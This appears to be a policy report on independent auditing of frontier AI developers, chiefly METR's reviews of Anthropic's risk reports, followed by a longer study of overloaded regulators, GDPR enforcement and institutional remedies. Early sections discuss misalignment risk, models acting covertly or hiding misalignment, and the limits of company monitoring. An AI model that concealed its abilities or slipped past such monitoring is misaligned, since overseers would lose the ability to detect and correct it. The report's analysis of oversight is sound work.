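A review in May 2026 showed the value of a careful outside reader. Anthropic had argued, partly from a staff survey, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no", that the sample was small, and that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion because its own tests and other evidence showed that the model was not capable enough.

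Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of July 15. It raises the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The estimate rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely.

Three METR staff members assessed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They called their review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently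 ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A review of this kind is useful, but it soon goes out of date. If a model is safe mainly because it is weak, each stronger model needs a new assessment, and this review appeared fourteen weeks after the date the report covered. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. But under the same terms, a company that received a worse review could have kept it from the public.

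Anthropic improved the terms that month by giving six METR staff members company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. It also gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

METR published two reviews on November 5 that drew on much more private information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The other review, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

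The second finding shows why access matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August with what it told METR. Anthropic publicly described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of two, but privately gave a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public statement was defensible, but it was more reassuring than the company's own analysis.

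Readers still have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that important material had been redacted. That is better than publishing nothing, but other researchers cannot check whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible readings.

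Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. These are serious objections to treating METR as a regulator, but they are less convincing as a reason to dismiss its findings, since METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence in public. METR has also traditionally relied on donations and refused payment for its evaluations, so it has less to lose than a firm that depends on fees.

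Other companies may be less forthcoming. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but under the pilot's terms a company could withdraw without the public learning of it. Under the accord, a company could choose a less skilled reviewer than METR and give it less to read.

### What protects investors from a lenient auditor?

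Amodei and other supporters of outside evaluation often point to finance, where companies also choose and pay their auditors. American law places safeguards on that arrangement, many of which Congress added after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from the company in 2000 for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work, and would have lost both sources of income if it lost the client.

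| Safeguard | Auditors of US public companies | Auditors under the AI accord |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | States license accountants, and firms register with a federal board | None |
| Standards | Common accounting and auditing rules | Apparently each company's own |
| Hiring | Independent directors choose and supervise the auditor | The company decides how to choose |
| Conflicts of interest | Auditors cannot own the client's shares or sell it most kinds of consulting; lead partners rotate every five years | No published rules |
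| Liability | Investors can sue over some misleading audits | Contract and general fraud law |
| Public supervisor | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects audits and can fine firms | None |

Accenture illustrates why rules on conflicts of interest matter. It has a large commercial partnership with Anthropic and sells clients services built on Anthropic's models. A financial auditor could not have such a relationship with a company it audits. Accenture may still do honest and competent work, but if the relationship broke down, it would lose business from the partnership as well as the audit fee.

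These safeguards have not made financial audits reliable enough to take for granted. The oversight board found serious deficiencies in about 46 percent of the audits it inspected in 2023, though the rate for all audits is probably lower because the board picks some of the riskier ones. But the board could find and publish those deficiencies, while no public body will be responsible for detecting poor work by AI auditors in January 2027.

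### The case for private auditors

The six companies can hire private auditors within weeks, whereas Congress had not passed a general AI safety law by December 2026. Duball reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive". Without private auditors, many of these companies may have no outside auditor for the next year or so.

Private organisations also have expertise that the government lacks. Very few people can judge whether a frontier model is hiding its abilities, and most of them work at AI companies or at nonprofits that collaborate with those companies. CAISSI would struggle to place a team inside each of six companies on its present budget. An embedded team can also see training and internal use, which a tester given only a finished model will miss.

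Private reviewers that depend on a company's consent are vulnerable, but they may still be freer to publish than a government office that depends on the president's. The White House halted CAISSI's public reports on American models in June 2026, while METR published three critical assessments of Anthropic that autumn.

Speed and expertise are good reasons to have private auditors examine systems and collect evidence, but weaker reasons to leave them with the whole duty, because neither helps when a company ignores the findings. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center went too far when he told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the harms. METR's corrections improved Anthropic's account of its risks without any of the three, although METR could not have made the company act on them.

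### Research centres, licences and embedded evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the government, rather than the AI company, pay the assessors. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA both sets the threshold for a "covered" model and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch its mistakes. The plan would have the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These private nonprofits work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. They would do the technical assessment, and federal agencies would still make the final decision.

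Review by the centres would remove the incentive to please developers, because the centres' agreements restrict outside work. The centres also have secure buildings and staff who have worked on classified projects. The federation acknowledges that another layer of review would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already hold Pentagon contracts.

However, existing contracts do not guarantee spare analysts. The Carnegie Mellon institute houses the CERT Coordination Center, which may already have too few analysts for the Treasury's clearinghouse. The centres would also depend on the Pentagon, which wants to use the models. The plan makes assessors more independent of companies but gives them no more authority. Since the framework under the order is voluntary, they would see only what developers agreed to show.

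Licensing would address the quality of auditors. The Frontier Act, the main AI safety bill before Congress, provides for licensed evaluators. Anthropic circulated a rival draft, leaked in October 2026, that would not require a licence. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered that draft stronger than the Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others. Because the draft would override so many state rules, Mowshowitz was not sure it would be better than no law.

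A licensed auditor could lose its licence for approving careless work, a risk that a private contract may not create. But someone has to write the exam, inspect the auditors and withdraw licences from bad ones. If Congress gave that job to an office with ten generalists, it would only move the shortage of expertise from the auditors to their supervisor. A similar system in the EU has already been held back because the authorities that approve its notified bodies were appointed late. Strict requirements could also favour large consulting firms over small nonprofits such as METR, which may know more about the models.

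The third proposal is to place evaluators inside companies permanently. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every frontier developer to give such teams access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside large banks. This proposal is the strongest of the three on access, because a team that sees daily work is harder to mislead with a polished report.

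Unlike the evaluators at Anthropic, bank examiners work for the government, have a legal right to the bank's records and can order it to change its practices, and the bank cannot remove them. METR has six people at Anthropic, while in 2012 one federal regulator had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase, who still failed to stop trades that lost the bank some $6 billion. Congress could give embedded evaluators a legal right to stay, and a duty to report serious findings to an agency that can act on them, without making them government employees. It could also charge developers a fee and let a public body choose the evaluators, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

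## Why do lawmakers assign duties this way, and what remedies have worked?

The White House could give six AI companies less than a month to hire outside auditors because audit firms and testing laboratories already existed. Lawmakers often assign duties to existing public bodies because it is faster than creating new ones. But speed is only one of several reasons that bodies receive duties they cannot carry out, and the right remedy depends on the reason. A rule tying new duties to new money might help if a legislature neglects to fund its laws, but a legislature that wants a weak enforcer would evade it.

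### Five explanations

In the US Congress, some committees write agencies' duties and others write their budgets, so members can vote for a duty without voting on the money for it. A president can also assign duties by order but cannot appropriate money for them. Pahlka and Greenway (2025) argue that debate in Washington concentrates on what government should do and neglects how to do it. If separating these decisions leads to duties that agencies cannot carry out, such duties should be rarer where the officials who write them must also fund them.

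Speed is the second explanation. An existing department has staff, lawyers and a payroll on the day a law takes effect, while a new agency may need years to hire people and write its first rules. Nearly four in five of the bodies that Schwab and colleagues found in AI laws and policies existed before they took on AI work. However, lawmakers may have chosen those bodies for their expertise rather than to save time. Records of a legislature that considered a new agency and dropped the idea to save time would be better evidence.

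Lawmakers may also accept a weak enforcer to get a law passed. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, examine how politicians control agencies through the procedures they impose. For example, when Congress revised the Clean Air Act in 1977, it rewrote in detail how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to make rules. The political scientist Terry Moe argued in 1989 that opponents of a new agency often have enough votes to demand a say in its design, and use that influence to make the agency less effective. Successive drafts of a bill would support this explanation if they showed that its backers gave up some of the enforcer's powers or funding in exchange for votes. New York State's RAISE Act is a counterexample, because negotiators added an oversight office before the governor signed it.

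Knill, Steinebach and Zink (2025), in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a book on overloaded agencies, describe a harsher version, in which a government may deliberately deprive an agency of resources and then use its failures to justify more cuts. They believe the second Trump administration has done this, and cite staff reductions of over 90 percent at the US Agency for International Development. The motive is their interpretation, which internal documents could confirm or refute.

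Fourth, lawmakers may mainly want to show concern. Announcing a duty takes almost no effort, and few voters learn whether the office later had enough engineers. If so, the law's sponsors would publicise it, request no money and ask no questions when the office missed a deadline. Some American lawmakers have done the opposite, including Representative Obernolte, who sought more money for the government's AI testing centre.

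Duties may also grow faster than staff without anyone intending it, because politicians gain credit for new policies and little for repealing old ones. Knill and colleagues counted environmental and social policies in six European countries from 1976 to 2020. Environmental policies grew by 662 percent on average and social policies by 28.3 percent, while administrative resources stagnated at best. The environmental figure is high partly because few such policies existed in 1976, and a count of policies does not measure the work each one creates. A similar test for AI would compare an agency's total duties with its staffing over time, since an AI duty may be the latest of many.

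### What do overloaded agencies neglect?

Strong political backing does not make up for missing staff, even in the president's own regulatory office. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of OMB, reviews agencies' important draft rules before they can take effect. *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control* (Bolton, Potter and Thrower, 2016) uses more than 22,000 OIRA reviews to study how politics and the office's capacity affected the length of a review.

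Reviews took longer when the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) had too few staff and too much work, and low capacity made it harder for the president to speed up priority rules. Unwillingness is a poor explanation for the second finding, because the president wanted these rules. Review time is a limited measure, though, since a quick review may be careless.

An agency that cannot do everything has to choose what to leave undone. Zink, Knill and Steinebach (2024), in *Bureaucratic overload and organizational policy triage*, call this *policy triage*. They studied 16 national agencies that handled social or environmental policy in Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy and the UK. They drew on 140 interviews, 41 with the agencies' staff and 99 with others in the field, such as local administrations. They rated how often each agency neglected tasks and how much the neglect mattered,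 treating cutbacks in public outreach as minor and abandoned inspections as severe.

Seven agencies had low levels of triage, five had medium levels and four had high levels. These are three of the worst cases:

- An interviewee estimated that Italy's environmental research institute neglected about 40 percent of its tasks. It had stopped doing research, although research is part of its mandate.
- Germany's pension insurer kept paying benefits but put off inquiries about people's pension accounts, even though account holders have a legal right to the information.
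- England's Environment Agency favoured work that brought in fees and cut the effort it spent on low-risk incidents. One officer said that nobody would inspect a site "unless there were dead fish floating everywhere".

These agencies protected work that brought in money, responded to emergencies or paid waiting claimants, and they cut monitoring and research. Much of AI oversight is monitoring and research, so an AI duty could be among the first tasks an overloaded department neglects, especially if outsiders cannot see the harm.

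Three conditions separated the best agencies from the worst. In all seven agencies with low triage, politicians could not easily shift blame to the agency, the agency could obtain more resources, and its staff were committed to making up for shortages. The four with high triage rated low on the first two conditions and no better than medium on the third. This pattern may be too neat, because the researchers rated both the conditions and the triage, and knowing that an agency was failing could have influenced how they judged its circumstances.

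*Bureaucratic Overload and Policy Triage* (Kaplaner, Knill and Steinebach, 2024) provides stronger evidence of cause and effect, using data on American factory inspections. It examines the Acid Rain Program, which limited emissions from power plants and, when it began in 1995, created work for only six of the EPA's ten regions. Staff numbers changed by similar amounts in those six regions and the other four, so the new work came without noticeable extra staff. The study covers 4,338 industrial sites from 1990 to 2001 and excludes inspections that the EPA carried out only for the new program.

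Before 1995, inspections followed similar trends in both groups of regions. By the program's third year, the chance of an EPA inspection in the six affected regions had fallen by 22.6 percentage points relative to the others. The draft has "percent", but its statistical model measures percentage points, which also fits its statement that about one plant in five was no longer inspected as before. In-person visits fell the most, and neither a small increase in remote checks nor state and local inspections made up for the drop.

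The difference between the regions disappeared around the time the program expanded to all ten, which makes it less likely that something peculiar to the first six caused the decline. The published version, *Administrative Overload and Policy Triage* (2025), also found a significant reduction in inspections.

### The case for naming a body first

Supporters of early mandates argue that public bodies rarely gain capacity until a law creates a need for it. A finance ministry has little reason to pay for AI inspectors at a body with no duty to inspect AI. Once a law names the body, its head can cite a legal duty when asking for money, recruit for specific jobs, and count the cases the office cannot handle. Those counts help in setting the budget, since nobody can calculate the right amount in advance, as Obernolte acknowledged about the testing centre. Companies can also start preparing once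 they know who will inspect them.

Lawmakers also have a political reason not to wait until an agency is fully equipped before giving it duties. If they did wait, opponents of regulation could block the funding and then cite the lack of staff as a reason to have no law. On this view, some early failures are acceptable if the alternative is having no regulator at all.

OIRA's history partly supports the argument. In 1981, President Ronald Reagan told the office to apply cost-benefit analysis to agencies' regulations. But *Beyond Structure and Process* (Rudalevige 2018) attributes the office's effectiveness less to that order than to a decade of presidential experiments before it and Reagan's continued investment afterward.

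The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a better test. From May 2018 it gave the data protection authorities of every member country much the same duties and required governments to provide the resources to perform them.

### Did the GDPR's regulators grow?

Ireland increased its data regulator's budget. Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the authority in the country where it has its European base, which for many of the largest technology companies is Ireland. The table combines ministers' answers to the Irish parliament, published by the Oireachtas (2018, 2019), with figures from Decision Marketing's *Irish boost budget for data regulator over GDPR fears*, Euronews (2025) and the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

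| Year | Budget | Staff | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | €1.9 million | Under 30 | Before the GDPR |
| 2016 | €4.7 million | 52 | EU adopts the GDPR |
| 2018 | €11.7 million | 83 in March | GDPR applies from May |
| 2024 | About €28 million | 251 | €652 million in fines |
| 2025 | €29.1 million | 295 | €531 million in fines |

Ireland's Data Protection Commission began issuing large fines only some time after its funding increased. Its first GDPR fine against a big technology company was €450,000, imposed on Twitter in December 2020. By the end of 2025 its fines totalled €4.04 billion, almost four times the total for France, which came second, according to RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines*. Ireland leads partly because so many large companies are based there. Companies can also appeal, as TikTok did over a €530 million fine in 2025.

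The Irish Data Protection Commission's budget had grown sixfold before the GDPR applied. Helen Dixon, then the commissioner, had warned that the new law would swamp the office, and the government considered a competent regulator critical to the country's digital economy. Even so, the commission requested another €5.9 million for 2020 and received €1.6 million (Brook, 2019, *Irish Data Protection Commission Disappointed With 2020 Budget*). The next year's increase brought its budget to €19.1 million (Law Society of Ireland, 2020, *DPC budget rises tenfold in seven years*).

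The commission still struggles to keep up. In 2025 it received 16,160 new cases, 45 percent more than the year before, and concluded 11,734. Many people had used AI to write their complaints, which added to the volume and complexity of the paperwork.

Slovakia's data protection authority had much the same duties as Ireland's, but those duties did not bring it more staff. The European Data Protection Board's *Overview on resources made available by Member States* (2022) reports that the Slovak authority's staff numbers fell in 2021 and did not rise in 2022. The authority called its situation "very critical". Staff numbers alone, however, do not show how much enforcement suffered.

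Lithuania falls between the two. Justice ministry auditors concluded in 2021 that its main data protection inspectorate needed 32 more posts, but it received 14. In 2022 the inspectorate had 52 employees and a budget of about €1.5 million. In 2024 it fined Vinted, a platform for second-hand clothes, about €2.4 million. A short-staffed regulator can therefore bring a large case, though it may have to neglect other work to do so.

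Ireland looks like the exception. Riehle's *GDPR in Practice* (2024) reports that the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) held 70 interviews with representatives of authorities in all 27 EU countries between June 2022 and June 2023. Most authorities lacked staff and money, according to FRA's *Lack of resources undermine EU data protection enforcement*. Regulators have an interest in reporting shortages, but the Lithuanian audit suggests that such complaints can be justified.

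Supporters of early mandates can reasonably reply that delaying the GDPR until authorities were ready might have meant waiting indefinitely. Most authorities in an earlier FRA study said in 2014, before the law existed, that they were underfunded and understaffed.

The GDPR's record suggests that a mandate can help a body grow if the government has its own reasons to fund that body and the law allows time to hire. An interviewee told Zink and colleagues that new resources usually took two to three years to arrive, even at Irish agencies that coped well with new duties. The GDPR allowed two years between adoption and enforcement, while Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 30 to 60 days for most of its tasks.

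### Which remedies have a record?

| Remedy | Main cost | What it can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Money written into the law | The full cost of the staff, and less freedom to move money later | Capacity |
| Capacity assessment before assignment | Officials' time and a slower law | Authority, access and capacity, if the assessment covers all three |
| Shared technical unit | Salaries for one team, and queues when several bodies need it at once | Capacity |
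| Secondments and faster hiring | Higher pay, vacancies at the lending organisation and possible conflicts of interest | Capacity |
| Fallback body | Staff at a second body who may not be needed | Whatever the first body lacks, if the second has it |
| Public reporting on each duty | Some staff time every year | None directly, but it can show which is missing |

General promises of funding have a poor record. The GDPR required governments to resource their data protection authorities properly, yet four years after enforcement began, a large majority of the authorities told the EDPB that they had too few staff. Article 70 of the AI Act makes a similar promise and, like the GDPR, sets no minimum. Lawmakers can make the promise easier to check by specifying a number of posts, but those posts may still go unfilled. Italy's data protection authority had 139 staff in 2022, although the law provided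 for 200. California's privacy agency had guaranteed funding from the start and still missed its first rulemaking deadline.

Assessing an agency's capacity before assigning it a duty has the most promising record. Knill and colleagues report that Denmark's environmental agency has formal procedures requiring policymakers to check whether new rules are feasible before enacting them. Danish policymakers rarely start an initiative without expanding the resources to carry it out. All four Danish agencies that Zink and colleagues studied had low levels of triage. Denmark differs from Italy and the UK in many other ways, so the assessments may only partly explain the low levels of triage.

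Such an assessment would suit AI duties because it can catch problems that money cannot solve. Before Executive Order 14365 gave the FCC its task, lawyers could have checked whether the commission had any power over AI models. An assessment could also compare the agencies being considered for a duty. Bednar (2025) found that US agencies' capacity to make policy varies more widely than people often assume, so the choice of agency can matter a great deal.

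Caps on the number of rules are less promising. Eighteen democracies have adopted schemes requiring governments to remove an old rule for each new one. Knill and colleagues doubt that these schemes do much, because ministries usually police themselves and the definition of a rule is often vague. They cite research showing that US agencies got around one scheme by bundling several provisions into a single rule.

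A shared technical unit makes sense when many bodies need the same scarce engineers, but it helps only if they use it. New York City's consumer department had arranged technical help with its hiring software law but did not use that help to judge violations. A rule requiring consultation in difficult cases would have taken few resources. Ireland's Digital Regulators Group, which brings together four regulators, has published a joint guide to digital regulation. This is weak evidence that a shared unit would work, because writing a guide together is much easier than sharing inspectors.

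Faster hiring only partly solves a staffing problem if people soon leave. Estonia's authority told the EDPB that its turnover had been above 30 percent for two years because of workload and pay. If 30 percent of staff leave each year, only about a third of any year's recruits will remain after three years. Ireland also has trouble competing on pay. A critic cited in The Irish Times' *Data protection offices need proper resources now more than ever* pointed out that the commission was offering €60,000 to €70,000 for a lead lawyer who would regulate some of the world's richest companies.

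Secondments can avoid part of the pay problem, because the home employer may keep paying the salary. But seconded staff eventually return to their employers, and someone on loan from an AI company might have to assess a model that company sells. There is little evidence on whether secondments improve oversight.

A fallback body has worked in American health insurance, though not smoothly. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 let each state run an insurance marketplace and required the federal government to run one wherever a state did not. When enrolment opened in October 2013, 36 states relied on the federal website, which failed almost immediately. Engineers repaired it within about two months, giving people in those states a marketplace their own governments had not built. A fallback body therefore needs enough staff in case many others fail at once. It also needs a duty to step in, which the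 European Commission lacks when AI standards are late.

Public reporting is cheap, but its results are mixed. Several US agencies posted AI inventories soon after the Stanford team publicised the gaps, yet most of GAO's 2023 recommendations stayed open for years. Reports would be more useful if they also showed the resources each body had requested and received. Politicians would then find it harder to blame an agency for a shortage they had created. Zink and colleagues list this difficulty among the conditions associated with less neglect.

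The reports should also cover a body's older duties. If the EPA had reported only on the Acid Rain Program in the late 1990s, Congress could have seen the new work getting done without learning that other factories were getting fewer inspections.
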